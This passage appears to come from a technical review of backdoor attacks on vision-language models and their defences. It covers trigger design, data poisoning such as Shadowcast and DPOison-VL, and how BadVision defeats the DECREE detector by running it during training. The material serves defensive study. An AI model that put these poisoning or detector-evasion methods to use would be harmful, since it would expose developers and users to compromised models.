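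To test how durable the backdoor was, the researchers fine-tuned the altered CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean images. The attack's average success rate fell from 100% to 94.17%. Many developers keep the encoder frozen, so they wouldn't retrain it at all. The test used only one set of clean data, so it doesn't show how much retraining would remove the backdoor.

### Choosing the target after the poisoning

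BadVision's attacker has to choose the target picture before altering the encoder, and changing the target later would require training and distributing another encoder. The programmable backdoor of Lin and colleagues avoids this by teaching the model a general rule instead of a single target.

For each poisoned example, the attacker pastes a small picture into the top-left corner of a photograph and replaces the photograph's caption with a description of the small picture. The small picture varies between examples, so the model can't succeed by memorizing one. It learns to describe whatever is in the corner and ignore the rest of the photograph. The attacker only contributes data, and the victim runs the training as usual.

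Later, the attacker chooses a caption and finds or generates a picture t that shows it. A visible picture in the corner would give the attack away, so the attacker computes noise δ that has a similar effect on a public encoder Φ:

minimize average of ‖ Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x with t in the corner) ‖, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and δ confined to the corner.

This takes about five minutes per target with 80 sample photographs, and the attacker doesn't need the victim's weights. A second version of the trigger replaces the corner with an optimized patch that can use any colours but must look different from t.

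The next table gives success rates on Flickr8k photographs that were not used in the poisoning. An attack counted as successful if a text-comparison model gave the output and the target caption a similarity of at least 0.6.

| Trigger in the corner | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen3-VL | MiniGPT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target picture itself | 92.0% | 80.3% | 81.7% |
| Optimized patch | 87.7% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
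| Noise, 16/255 | 86.0% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Noise, 8/255 | 69.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% |

When the models received the target picture alone, their descriptions passed the same test only 86% to 90% of the time, so the patch and the stronger noise worked about as well as the models' captioning allows. The fainter noise scored 19 to 24 points lower than the patch.

This noise is faint but confined to one corner of the image. The corner measures 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of a 224 by 224 image. With a corner half as wide, the success rate on LLaVA fell to 67.7% for the patch and 37.0% for the noise at 8/255. Cropping would remove the trigger if the defender knew where to crop, but the attacker can train the model to respond to triggers in random places. That version of the attack succeeded 85.7% of the time with noise at 16/255.

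The attacker also changes the image more than the noise budget indicates. Lin and colleagues slightly blur the corner before adding the noise, and the 86.0% result for LLaVA includes this step. In a separate test with one target and 80 sample photographs, noise at 8/255 succeeded on 92.2% of new images with the blur and 42.3% without it. At 16/255, the rates were 95.0% and 64.8%. Blurring can change a pixel next to a sharp edge by far more than 8 levels out of 255, and a viewer might notice a blurred square in an otherwise crisp photograph.

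For a more realistic trial, the team took 200 captions, generated a picture for each and tried the resulting triggers on 20 photographs. The patch succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 83.7% for noise at 16/255 and 53.7% at 8/255. At 8/255, only 29% of the captions had a trigger that worked on more than 80% of photographs, so an attacker who needs one particular caption could not rely on noise that faint.

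The noise has little effect on a clean model, which mentioned the target in 0.7% of cases at 8/255 and 1.7% at 16/255. BadVision's type of noise had a much larger effect on clean CLIP. This is probably because Lin and colleagues' noise imitates a small picture in the corner of a photograph, and a model without the backdoor hasn't been trained to describe only that corner.

Adding triggers to TrojVLM, an older attack, didn't make it as flexible as the programmable backdoor. A version of TrojVLM with several targets succeeded 97.6% of the time on the trigger-target pairs it was trained on, but never on new pairs. The programmable backdoor, with noise at 16/255, succeeded 90.6% of the time on familiar pairs and 86.0% on new ones.

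### A trigger made from another picture's frequencies

FreqDoor's attacker doesn't optimize the trigger. The Fourier transform can express any image as a sum of wave patterns. Slow waves describe gradual changes in brightness, and fast waves describe fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. The phases largely determine where edges and objects appear.

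The attacker selects some of the waves and mixes in amplitudes from a second picture. If Aₖ is the amplitude of wave k in the clean image and Sₖ its amplitude in the second picture, the new amplitude is

A′ₖ = (1 − α)Aₖ + αSₖ,

where α sets the strength of the trigger. All the other amplitudes and all the phases stay the same, so the photograph still shows the same scene. Converting the waves back into pixels spreads the change over the whole image.

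This attacker has full access to the victim's model, trains its connector and distributes the trained model. Whenever the trigger is present, the model inserts the attacker's text into an otherwise ordinary answer. The success rates for captioning and question answering were as follows.

| Task and test set | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, Flickr8k | 99.6% | 99.8% | 98.4% |
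| Captions, COCO | 89.3% | 83.6% | 54.5% |
| Questions, VQAv2 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 79.6% |
| Questions, OK-VQA | 98.1% | 85.9% | 89.6% |

Prodhan and colleagues attribute the lower rates on COCO to its more varied images and captions. They list no rates for clean images, so the table doesn't show how often the inserted text appears without the trigger.

The attack had little effect on the rest of the model's answers to questions. BLIP-2 scored 56.1 on VQAv2 with clean images and 56.0 with triggered ones. Captions deteriorated more. InstructBLIP's captions for triggered Flickr8k images, with the attacker's text removed, scored about 15% lower on METEOR, a measure of overlap with human captions.

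These results seem to conflict with *BackdoorVLM*'s finding that a wave pattern over the image almost never produced a refusal or an injected phrase. But FreqDoor's attacker has much more control, choosing the loss and training on data in which 40% of the examples contain the trigger. The benchmark poisoned only about 1% of the data and left the training to the victim. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether FreqDoor's way of mixing frequencies makes a better trigger.

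FreqDoor's change is also larger than the word "imperceptible" suggests. At the default strength, Prodhan and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a standard measure of image distortion) of about 27.7 decibels. This corresponds to a typical change of about 10 levels out of 255 per colour value, whereas BadVision's noise changes each value by at most 8. Gradual shifts in brightness may still be harder to see than grain of the same strength.

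When the researchers weakened the trigger by reducing the typical change to about 6 levels, its success rate in a smaller test fell from 84.4% to 31.6% on InstructBLIP and from 46.8% to 20.4% on LLaVA. Retraining the models for the weaker trigger might have helped, but the researchers didn't do this. Nearly all the effect came from the slow waves. A trigger confined to those worked 50% to 56% of the time on the three models, while one confined to medium or fast waves worked at most 4% of the time.

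### Random noise and noise as part of a combination

*Phantasia* (2026) uses Gaussian noise as its trigger, which requires neither an optimization nor a second picture. This is the kind of random variation that cameras produce in poor light, and the attack limits how much it changes each pixel. The rationale for using Gaussian noise is that natural camera noise could then activate the backdoor without any action by the attacker.

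Whether ordinary camera noise can set off the backdoor depends on what the model has learned. If the attacker reuses one fixed sample of noise, a camera will practically never reproduce it, since two independent samples of 338,688 values typically have a correlation of about 0.002. If the model has learned to respond to noisy images in general, ordinary night-time photographs could set off the backdoor, which would make the trigger implicit.

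In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) use noise as one part of a combined trigger for SmolVLA, a small model that controls a robot arm. The attacker poisons 20% of the demonstrations. One version of the backdoor requires both an altered reading of the arm's joint positions and noise of up to 32/255 over every camera frame. The noise consists of two checkerboard patterns of equal strength, each intended to be too weak to work alone.

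On a cube-sorting task, this version worked 79% of the time with the full trigger and never with an incomplete one. On a pick-and-place task, it worked 43% of the time with the full trigger and 46% with an incomplete one, so the model had not learned to respond only when both signals were present. Another version also requires a code word in the instruction, while a second code word suppresses the attack. It succeeded 71% and 63% of the time on the two tasks and never when the suppressing word was present. These rates come from 100 recorded frames. It is unclear from them how much the noise contributed, since a version with the altered joint reading and the code words but no noise did about as well, at 67% and 66%.

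### Noise only in the training images

In Shadowcast, the noise disguises the poisoned training images and plays no part afterwards. The attacker wants the model to describe one concept as another, for example junk food as healthy food. They begin with a photograph x_d of a healthy meal and a text that truthfully praises its nutrients. They then add noise to make the encoder's output resemble its output for a photograph x_o of junk food:

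minimize ‖ E(x_p) − E(x_o) ‖, with ‖x_p − x_d‖ ≤ 8/255,

where x_p is the finished poisoned image. A reviewer sees a healthy meal with a matching description. The language model receives vectors that resemble those for junk food, together with a text about healthy eating. After fine-tuning on such examples, it describes real photographs of junk food as nutritious.

The vision encoder is usually frozen during training, which helps the attacker. When the victim trains on the images, the encoder produces the same misleading vectors as it did when the attacker computed the noise.

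Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. In label attacks, the model confuses one thing with another, such as a check-engine light with a low-fuel light. In persuasion attacks, it writes a misleading account, such as one describing video games as good for children's physical health. Human evaluators found the manipulated responses coherent. The attacker can compute the noise using only the victim's vision encoder, or using a different model. Poisoned images made with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2 also affected LLaVA-1.5.

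Liu and Zhang later tested how wide a range of images Shadowcast could work on. They tried to make LLaVA-1.5-7B describe other images as a cat lying on a rug. When all of those images showed golden retrievers, the attack succeeded 86% of the time. When they computed the noise from randomly chosen photographs and tested the model on equally varied ones, the attack succeeded 3.4% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version gave almost the same results.

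The attack's design suggests a reason for the low figure. Photographs of golden retrievers produce similar vectors, so the poisoned examples all train the model to link one small region with the cat. Random photographs produce vectors spread over the whole space, so each poisoned example affects a different region, where clean examples also train the model to give the correct description. Shadowcast was not designed to affect every image, so the result reflects a limit of its design rather than a failure to reproduce the attack.

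Prodhan and colleagues list a 100% success rate for Shadowcast on BLIP-2, but their comparison separates clean from triggered inputs when the model is used. The original attack has no triggered inputs, so they must have tested an adaptation, and their figure doesn't contradict the 3.4%.

*DPOison-VL* (2026) extends Shadowcast's approach to a different stage of training, direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better. The attacker contributes a few of these pairs and alters only the images, with noise too faint to see. The trained model should then give a chosen wrong answer about clean images of the target while answering correctly about others. The attacker needs the initial model's full weights, which is more than Shadowcast requires, but the threat is relevant to any developer who accepts preference data from outside.

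*CBV* (2026) also uses poisoned images that look normal, but it plants a conventional backdoor, so later inputs need a trigger to activate it. The attacker, who knows nothing about the victim's model, publishes a poisoned dataset and waits for someone to train on it. Unlike with Shadowcast and *DPOison-VL*, a defender who misses the poisoned examples has another chance to detect the attack when a triggered image arrives.

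## Searching the model for a trigger

A defender who has a model's weights but none of its training data can still test it for a planted backdoor through trigger inversion. Like an attacker searching for adversarial noise, the defender adjusts an image step by step until the model misbehaves. A large enough change makes any model misbehave, so the defender judges whether there is a backdoor by how small a change was needed.

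### Starting from a list of classes

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, applies this idea to image classifiers. The search adjusts a pattern t and a mask a, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. An image x with the candidate trigger becomes

x′ = (1 − a) · x + a · t.

The pattern covers a pixel completely where a is 1, leaves it unchanged where a is 0, and blends with it at values in between. For each class, the defender looks for the smallest mask that makes the classifier assign images of other classes to that class.

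Getting a clean road sign classifier to label every image as a speed limit sign takes a fairly large change to the images, and the change needed for any other class is roughly as large. If an attacker has trained the classifier to respond to a small sticker, the attacker's target class needs a much smaller change than the rest. Neural Cleanse expresses this gap as an anomaly index and treats a value above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

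Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, showed why this kind of search works poorly for encoders that developers share and reuse. They tested a backdoored encoder whose target was a picture of the digit 1 from a collection of house numbers. A house-number classifier trained on top of it had an anomaly index of 2.18, just high enough for detection. Two other classifiers built on the same encoder, one for road signs and one for animals and vehicles, scored only 1.49 and 1.23. Neither had a class for the digit 1, so there was no suspicious class to find.

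To use Neural Cleanse on an encoder, a defender would therefore have to guess the attacker's target and train a classifier that includes it. A multimodal model that writes free text has no list of classes. Liu and Zhang point out that BadVision's target is a picture, and nobody can try every possible picture.

### Making all images look alike

Feng and colleagues designed DECREE to search for a trigger without a target. It relies on the fact that training an encoder to make every triggered image resemble one target also makes the triggered images resemble one another. In a test with 1,024 small photographs, the average cosine similarity between a clean encoder's outputs for two different images was about 0.22, and adding a patch raised it only to 0.29. On an encoder with a backdoor for that patch, the patch raised it from 0.24 to 0.99.

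The defender doesn't know the patch, so DECREE looks for any mask and pattern that have this effect. It tries to

minimize the average of a, subject to average cos( E(x′ᵢ), E(x′ⱼ) ) > 0.99,

where E is the encoder and the second average covers all pairs of images in a batch. Every image gets the same mask and pattern. This search always has a solution, because a mask of 1 everywhere replaces all the images with the same picture. What matters is how far below that extreme the search can go.

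DECREE's score is the average of a. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), an attack paper that reproduces the detector, defines the score as the share of each pixel that the pattern replaces, averaged over the image. A score of 0.05 could mean that the pattern completely covers 5% of the image or replaces 5% of every pixel. DECREE flags an encoder if the score is below 0.1.

The search assumes that making different images produce similar outputs takes a smaller change to each image in a backdoored encoder than in a clean one. Backdoor training creates a dense region in the encoder's output space, close to the outputs for ordinary images, so a small change to any image is enough to move its output there. A clean encoder has no such region, so making its outputs similar requires replacing much more of each image.

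A defender needs the encoder's weights and some ordinary images, which don't have to come from the training data. In one test, the score was almost the same with 50 images as with 1,000. The search took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders. Neural Cleanse took several minutes, plus an hour to train a classifier for it.

### Where DECREE works

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean encoders and 333 with patch backdoors. It caught 330 of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged two clean ones. In all three missed cases, the attacker's target was a set of captions instead of a picture. The captions varied slightly, so training drew the triggered images into a looser cluster.

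The recovered trigger didn't have to match the attacker's. A patch that covered 19% of the image scored only 0.049, because the encoder had learned to respond to part of it. The patch's colour made more difference. White patches scored 0.037 on average, while green and purple ones scored about 0.08, closer to the threshold.

These results are good, but 300 of the 444 encoders processed images of only 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers also included only strong backdoors, requiring a success rate of at least 99% when the target was a picture. DECREE missed a weaker patch attack that succeeded less than 10% of the time, giving it a score of about 0.23.

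DECREE was also designed for patches. The CTRL attack, which spreads its trigger over the whole image, scored about 0.23 as well. At the time, whole-image triggers seemed a minor threat to encoders. Feng and colleagues tried two from research on classifiers, one that warps the picture slightly and one that hides a different pattern in each image. Both succeeded about 10% of the time on a task with ten classes, no better than guessing. BadVision later overcame this low success rate by optimizing its noise first.

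A scan of the encoder also can't reveal a backdoor in another component. TrojVLM and FreqDoor alter the connector, and most of the poisoning experiments in *BackdoorVLM* kept the vision encoder frozen. These attacks leave the encoder unchanged, so DECREE would give it the same score as before the attack.

### How BadVision passes the test

Liu and Zhang ran DECREE on their own encoders and on versions attacked with BadEncoder, an older method that uses a white patch. The table also includes partial versions of BadVision, which show how much each part of the attack helps hide it.

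| Encoder | DECREE score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, clean | 0.223 | No |
| CLIP, BadEncoder's patch | Below 0.1 | Yes |
| CLIP, optimized noise trigger only | 0.051 | Yes |
| CLIP, noise trigger and training to ignore random noise | 0.093 | Yes |
| CLIP, full BadVision | 0.220 | No |
| CLIP, BadVision without a target picture | 0.157 | No |
| EVA, BadEncoder's patch | Below 0.1 | Yes |
| EVA, full BadVision | 0.498 | No |

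The full attack left CLIP with almost the same score as the clean encoder. The trigger's invisibility doesn't explain this, because an attack with the same kind of optimized noise but no further precautions scored 0.051, well inside the range that DECREE flags. A person would probably have missed that trigger in the images, but a search of the weights easily found a small change with a similar effect.

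The difference comes from the decoy patterns that BadVision's attacker uses to keep the encoder from becoming oversensitive to noise other than the trigger. The attacker finds these patterns much as DECREE does, by searching for noise that makes the encoder's outputs similar, and repeats the search as the encoder changes. In effect, the attacker runs a version of the detector during training and removes whatever the detector finds, except the real trigger.

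Training the encoder to ignore random noise raised the score only to 0.093. Random noise seldom points in the directions a detector would exploit, so most of the extra sensitivity remained.

Feng and colleagues had already considered an attacker who knows about DECREE. Their version tried to spread the triggered images apart so that they no longer formed a dense cluster. This raised the score above the threshold, but at a cost:

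| Strength of the evasion term | Attack success rate | DECREE score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 0.084 |
| 1.0 | 69.9% | 0.140 |
| 2.0 | 31.0% | 0.276 |

They concluded that evading DECREE while keeping a high success rate was difficult. That was reasonable for an attack that scatters its own triggered images, since scattering them conflicts with moving them to one target. BadVision avoids this conflict by leaving the triggered images close together and preventing other perturbations from moving images into the cluster. Its success rate on CLIP stayed at 100%.

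The version without a target picture leaves less for a search to detect, because training can push the triggered images away from one another without weakening the attack. It still scored lower than the clean encoder, so a defender with a stricter threshold might notice it. But raising the threshold to 0.16 to catch this version would still miss the targeted one, which scored 0.220.

The test gives one score for each combination of encoder and attack. It shows that an attacker who trains against this kind of search can defeat DECREE. A search with a different objective might still find sensitivities that the training did not remove, at least until attackers train against that objective too.

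### Would DECREE flag the real trigger?

Liu and Zhang matched BadVision's noise and BadEncoder's white patch by the total change in colour values. In a 336 by 336 image, the noise adds up to at most

338,688 × 8/255 ≈ 10,625

on a scale where turning one value from fully dark to fully bright counts as 1. That is 3.1% of the largest possible total, the same as for a plainly visible patch of about 60 by 60 pixels.

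DECREE, however, measures the share of each pixel that the pattern replaces, which can differ from the change in colour. Blending a black pixel with white brightens it by 8 levels if white replaces 8/255 of it, or 3.1%. A mid-grey pixel is only half as far from white, so the same brightening requires a share of about 6.3%. An imitation of BadVision's noise made by blending would therefore score around 0.03 to 0.06 on most images. It would also reduce the photograph's contrast by a few per cent, which probably matters little.

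Both figures are below 0.1, so the real trigger is small enough for DECREE to flag. Spreading a faint change over the whole image doesn't hide it from a detector that measures the total change. BadVision's training protects it by making the trigger hard to find. Liu and Zhang expect the encoder to look clean unless the search finds the exact trigger.

Even then, the trigger would have to meet DECREE's other condition, an average similarity above 0.99 between triggered images. On CLIP, BadVision's triggered images have a similarity of about 0.85 to the target. If each image missed the target in an unrelated direction, the similarity between two of them would be only about

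0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72.

The similarity would be higher if the embeddings all missed the target in much the same direction. The real trigger could therefore be small enough and still fail the similarity test. A defender could accept a lower similarity, but clean encoders would then also pass with smaller changes, which might narrow the gap between clean and backdoored encoders.

### Letting universal noise reveal the target

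Sun, Li and colleagues, in *InverTune*, a paper from the NDSS security conference in February 2026, use universal noise as a tool for the defence. InverTune is a way of removing backdoors from CLIP models, and it begins by working out what the attacker's target is. The defender computes a universal perturbation that makes the model mislabel images, without choosing which wrong label it should give. The defender then checks which label has become more common:

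target = the label y with the largest P(y with noise) − P(y without noise).

The premise is that a backdoor makes one particular wrong answer easy to produce. Noise optimized only to make the model wrong will therefore tend to produce that answer, even if the noise looks nothing like the trigger.

In the second step, the defender inverts a trigger for that label, again with a mask and a pattern. The search favors images that match the target text while keeping the mask small and the picture close to the original. In the third step, the defender finds the neurons that react most strongly to the inverted trigger and fine-tunes them until they react to triggered images as they do to clean ones.

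Sun and colleagues tested this on six attacks, all with "mushroom" as the target. The first three in the table use patches, and the others spread the trigger over the image. The rises are in percentage points, and the last two columns give each attack's success rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

| Attack and trigger | Rise in "mushroom" | Next largest rise | Success before | Success after |
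|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, patch of random noise | 39.9 | 23.3 | 87.7% | 0.02% |
| BadEncoder, white patch | 4.2 | 0.6 | 80.1% | 1.02% |
| BadCLIP, optimized patch | 97.2 | 2.1 | 98.4% | 0.49% |
| Blended, faint second picture | 61.1 | 4.8 | 96.4% | 0.14% |
| SIG, wave pattern | 37.4 | 17.6 | 82.6% | 0.28% |
| WaNet, slight warping | 26.4 | 26.0 | 96.2% | 0.09% |

InverTune found the right label every time and removed spread-out triggers as well as it removed patches. For patches, the inverted trigger appeared in the right corner of the image. For the other attacks, it was an irregular pattern that didn't resemble the original but still activated the backdoor 76% to 91% of the time. This was enough for the repair because InverTune only needs a trigger that excites the same neurons as the original, whereas DECREE has to find one below a fixed size.

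The repair lowered ordinary accuracy by about two to five percentage points for five of the attacks and raised it slightly for BadEncoder. After conventional fine-tuning on 500,000 clean examples, BadCLIP still succeeded 86% of the time.

The first step was less reliable than the final results suggest. For WaNet, "mushroom" beat the next label, "agaric", by less than half a percentage point. An agaric is a kind of mushroom, so a mistake would have done little harm. When the researchers deliberately used "agaric" as the label for BadCLIP, the attack's success rate after the repair was still only 0.97%. It was 49.4% with "maillot", the third-ranked label, and 78.9% with "bee", chosen at random.

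InverTune therefore needs a list of possible targets again. Sun and colleagues use the 1,000 ImageNet labels and argue that a target outside the list will usually closely resemble one on it. This is plausible for a fungus or a fruit, but much less so for a politician or an advertising slogan, which the agaric test doesn't cover.

The universal noise can't replace the inverted trigger either. Fine-tuning the models on images with that noise instead still left the six attacks with an average success rate of 53%. On BadCLIP, noise aimed specifically at the mushroom label worked better but still left the success rate at 33%. The noise and the trigger produce the same wrong answer through different mechanisms inside the model, so fine-tuning against one leaves the model largely vulnerable to the other.

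The team also designed two attacks to resist inversion. Both build on BadCLIP's patch and try mainly to disrupt the second step. In the harder case, the inverted trigger worked only 63.5% of the time, but the repair still reduced the real trigger's success rate to 0.01%.

BadVision would challenge InverTune's first step, which depends on universal noise leading to the target, because BadVision trains the encoder to ignore universal noise other than the real trigger. BadVision was not among the six attacks tested, and none of the spread-out triggers in those tests was optimized noise as faint as 8/255. InverTune might still find something, since it searches for noise that causes wrong labels, while BadVision's training removes noise that makes outputs alike. However, the results for wave patterns and warping are not evidence that it would.

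### Searching for trigger words

Text is different because the defender can't change a word by a tiny amount. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-piece triggers. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by searching the vectors that represent words inside the model. These can change gradually, and the result doesn't have to correspond to a real word.

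The detector AMDET scans the text encoders of CLIP and similar models. These encoders normally give each word in a sentence a somewhat distinct vector. When the sentence contains the trigger, the encoder's attention concentrates on it, and the vectors for all the words become alike, with an average similarity of around 0.8. AMDET relies on this similarity between words within one sentence, whereas DECREE compares the outputs for different images.

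The defender inserts an artificial vector v near the start of several thousand ordinary sentences and adjusts it to minimize three terms:

L(v) = −(similarity among the words) + λ · (similarity to the normal output) + γ · (similarity to a trusted model's output),

where λ and γ are constants. The first term looks for the uniformity that a trigger causes. The second requires the inserted vector to change the meaning of the sentence, and the third requires the suspect model to respond differently from a trusted one, such as OpenAI's original CLIP. Clean models can also contain vectors with backdoor-like effects, so AMDET adds a check on how smoothly the loss rises around v.

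Wang and colleagues tested 1,800 backdoored models and 1,800 clean ones fine-tuned on ordinary captions. Precision is the share of flagged models that had a backdoor, and recall is the share of backdoored models that AMDET flagged. F1 combines the two.

| Text encoder | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.3–87.7% | 90.7–91.7% | 89.2–89.4% |
| LongCLIP | 87.9–88.3% | 94.7–98.0% | 91.1–92.9% |
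| SigLIP | 100% | 78.7–79.7% | 88.1–88.7% |
| Average | 91.9% | 88.9% | 89.9% |

The ranges cover attacks that link the trigger to a target text and attacks that link it to a target picture. A scan took about 4 to 6.5 minutes on average. Recall stayed above 90% for triggers of up to 15 word pieces on CLIP, but fell to about 80% when the researchers planted several triggers in one model.

The precision figures depend on half the models being backdoored, and the share on a public website is probably much lower. If the clean models were divided evenly among the tests, AMDET wrongly flagged roughly 13% of the clean CLIP models. At that rate, if 10 of 1,000 models on a download site had backdoors, AMDET would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 130 clean models, so about one warning in fifteen would be correct. Precision may also vary with the test set. In smaller experiments on CLIP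 with the same main settings, it was 75.7%.

The trusted model is essential, since AMDET detected none of the backdoored models in the test without the third term. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, the target or the training data, but must have an earlier version of the model that they have good reason to trust. Comparing the two models' weights directly wouldn't show whether the newer one has a backdoor, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights.

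An attacker who knew about AMDET and penalized uniform word vectors during training gained very little. AMDET's recall stayed at 96% or higher, and the attack still worked at least 97.5% of the time. This is encouraging, but the attacker only added a penalty for the trigger they already had. BadVision got past DECREE by repeatedly running the search during training and removing what it found, which this attacker didn't try.

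AMDET searches only for text triggers, so it can't detect patches or noise in images. It is useful for search engines and image generators that rely on a CLIP text encoder. LLaVA uses only CLIP's vision encoder and sends the user's words directly to its language model. Neither AMDET nor DECREE can detect a trigger word planted in that language model, like the made-up word that worked almost every time in *BackdoorVLM*.

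## Inspecting training data and incoming inputs

Scanning the weights can't expose AnyDoor, which leaves them unchanged, and BadVision's attacker trains the encoder to pass the scan. Defenders can also check the training data, and later the images and questions the model receives. Some checks rely on the trigger's location, such as one small region of the image, and an attacker can defeat them by spreading the trigger over the whole image. Others rely on the trigger's effect, such as forcing the same answer to every question, and may still detect a trigger that is spread out.

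### Outliers among the training examples

Spectral Signatures, a method from 2018, looks for poisoned examples in the model's internal vectors. The defender runs every training example through the model, records its vector hᵢ, and finds the direction v along which the vectors vary most. Each example then gets the score

sᵢ = [ (hᵢ − h̄) · v ]²,

where h̄ is the average vector. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores.

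This works if the trigger shifts the poisoned vectors in a common direction by a large enough distance d. If a share η of the examples is poisoned, the shift adds η(1 − η)d² to the variance in that direction. At a poisoning rate of 1%, d must be about ten times the largest ordinary standard deviation for the added variance to match the natural variance. With a smaller shift, v may reflect a harmless difference, such as that between indoor and outdoor photographs.

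Prodhan and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures, Beatrix and STRIP on FreqDoor, which mixes the frequencies of a second picture into an image. Beatrix looks for unusual correlations between the model's internal activations. STRIP superimposes other images on the input and checks whether the output stays suspiciously stable. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a triggered image scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The figures in brackets show the share of triggered images caught at a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean images.

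| Detector | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 0.583 (12.2%) | 0.485 (4.4%) | 0.463 (7.6%) |
| Beatrix | 0.990 (57.6%) | 0.810 (21.6%) | 0.578 (5.0%) |
| STRIP | 0.870 (60.0%) | 0.842 (50.6%) | 0.433 (34.4%) |

Spectral Signatures did little better than guessing on any of the models. The paper's abstract highlights this detector's scores on InstructBLIP and LLaVA, but the other two detectors did much better on BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. LLaVA was the only model on which all three failed. STRIP's 34.4% detection rate there is useless because the same threshold flagged 53.1% of clean images.

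One of Beatrix's results can't be right as it stands. If a detector catches 57.6% of triggered images at a false alarm rate of 5%, its AUROC can be at most

0.05 × 0.576 + 0.95 × 1 ≈ 0.979,

which is below the reported 0.990. The two figures may come from different sets of images. Beatrix clearly detected something on BLIP-2, but it's uncertain how much.

The Spectral Signatures result also depends on the proportion of triggered images. The method assumes that poisoned examples are a minority, but 40% of FreqDoor's training examples contain the trigger. If a set were evenly divided, the clean and triggered groups would be equally far from the average vector, so the AUROC would be about 0.5 even if the trigger separated the groups perfectly. A result close to chance is therefore weak evidence that FreqDoor's trigger has no effect on the vectors.

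FreqDoor's victim never receives the poisoned training set, because the attacker distributes a finished model. A defender would have to apply these detectors to incoming images, where false alarms add up. If 100 of a million uploaded images contained the trigger, STRIP on BLIP-2 would catch about 60 and wrongly flag about 50,000 clean images.

### Image-text pairs for CLIP

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) considers a defender who controls the training of a CLIP model but whose data may be poisoned. The defender doesn't know the trigger, the target or the poisoning rate. The method scores each image-text pair, and the defender either rejects pairs that score above a threshold or removes a fixed percentage of the data.

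The paper examines SLOF, LID and DAO, three scores from research on local outliers. SLOF, for example, compares how crowded the space is around a vector and around its neighbours. A small group of poisoned examples can stand out in this comparison even if it doesn't change the main direction of variation in the whole dataset.

How isolated a poisoned image looks depends on which images it is compared with. BadCLIP++ poisons 1,500 of 500,000 pairs and draws the triggered images into a tight cluster, so each poisoned image would have hundreds of close neighbours in the whole dataset and might look normal. A random sample of 1,000 pairs would contain only about three poisoned ones, which would be much more isolated.

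Local scores don't depend on the trigger's shape, so they could in principle expose a patch or whole-image noise. They are less suited to Shadowcast, whose noise makes the encoder place a photograph of a healthy meal among images of junk food, where it has plenty of ordinary neighbours. Comparing the image's vector with its caption would make more sense, since the caption still describes healthy food.

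A second approach does depend partly on location. In *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), the defender uses a poisoned CLIP model to list the objects in an image, then gives the list to a segmentation model, which divides the image into labelled regions. An object that CLIP lists but the segmentation model can't find may be the attacker's target. The defender then crops the regions and runs each one through CLIP.

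This should work best on patches. If CLIP identifies a banana only in the crop that contains a coloured square, the square is probably the trigger. With whole-image noise, every crop contains part of the pattern, so cropping is less likely to isolate a cause. The first comparison could still reveal that CLIP identifies a banana where there is none. The experiments use a model trained with 1,500 poisoned pairs.

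### Training on data that may be poisoned

Fang and colleagues try to weaken the backdoor during fine-tuning without identifying the poisoned examples. For each training image, they make a second version in which they mask, scramble or replace with noise a random region covering 1% to 5% of the picture. The model processes both versions, and the training minimizes

L = L(task) + λ₁ · L(features) + λ₂ · L(similarity) + λ₃ · L(entropy).

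The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second keeps the model's internal vectors for the two versions close together, so that it relies less on any one region. The third penalizes the model for producing nearly identical word probabilities for both versions, because a backdoored model tends to repeat the attacker's output even when the rest of the picture changes. The last discourages overconfident predictions.

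The third term penalizes even correct agreement between the two versions. If a photograph shows a bus, for example, the model should mention a bus in both. This may be why the caption score on clean COCO images fell from 98.9 to 89.4 on OpenFlamingo, an open model tested along with Otter and BLIP-2.

The attacks made the models mention bananas, and 5% of the training examples were poisoned. The table gives the success rates on COCO.

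| Trigger | OpenFlamingo, no defence | OpenFlamingo, defended | Otter, defended | BLIP-2, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.9% | 48.7% | 55.0% | 52.1% |
| Blended second picture | 98.5% | 58.6% | 60.4% | 58.1% |
| Slow brightness pattern | 98.9% | 38.7% | 42.8% | 40.1% |
| Slight warping | 96.7% | 45.8% | 48.4% | 46.2% |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 98.1% | 27.1% | 32.8% | 30.6% |
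| Image and text trigger together | 98.9% | 30.7% | 35.3% | 34.0% |

The defence roughly halved the success rate of a patch, so an attacker who could submit two images would still have a good chance of succeeding. In a test on another dataset, Flickr30k, patches succeeded 53.0% of the time against this defence, compared with 71.3% against pruning suspicious neurons, 79.6% against filtering by entropy and 88.5% against STRIP.

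Fang and colleagues suggest that global and adaptive triggers are harder to suppress because their defence changes only small regions of an image. Their results support this only for the blended picture. The brightness pattern and the warping also affect the whole image, but after the defence both succeeded less often than the patch. The pattern that adapts to each image had the lowest success rate of all.

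The method roughly doubles the computation needed for training but adds none when running the finished model. It can't help someone who downloads an already backdoored model unless they fine-tune it again, which the experiments don't test.

### Replacing the question

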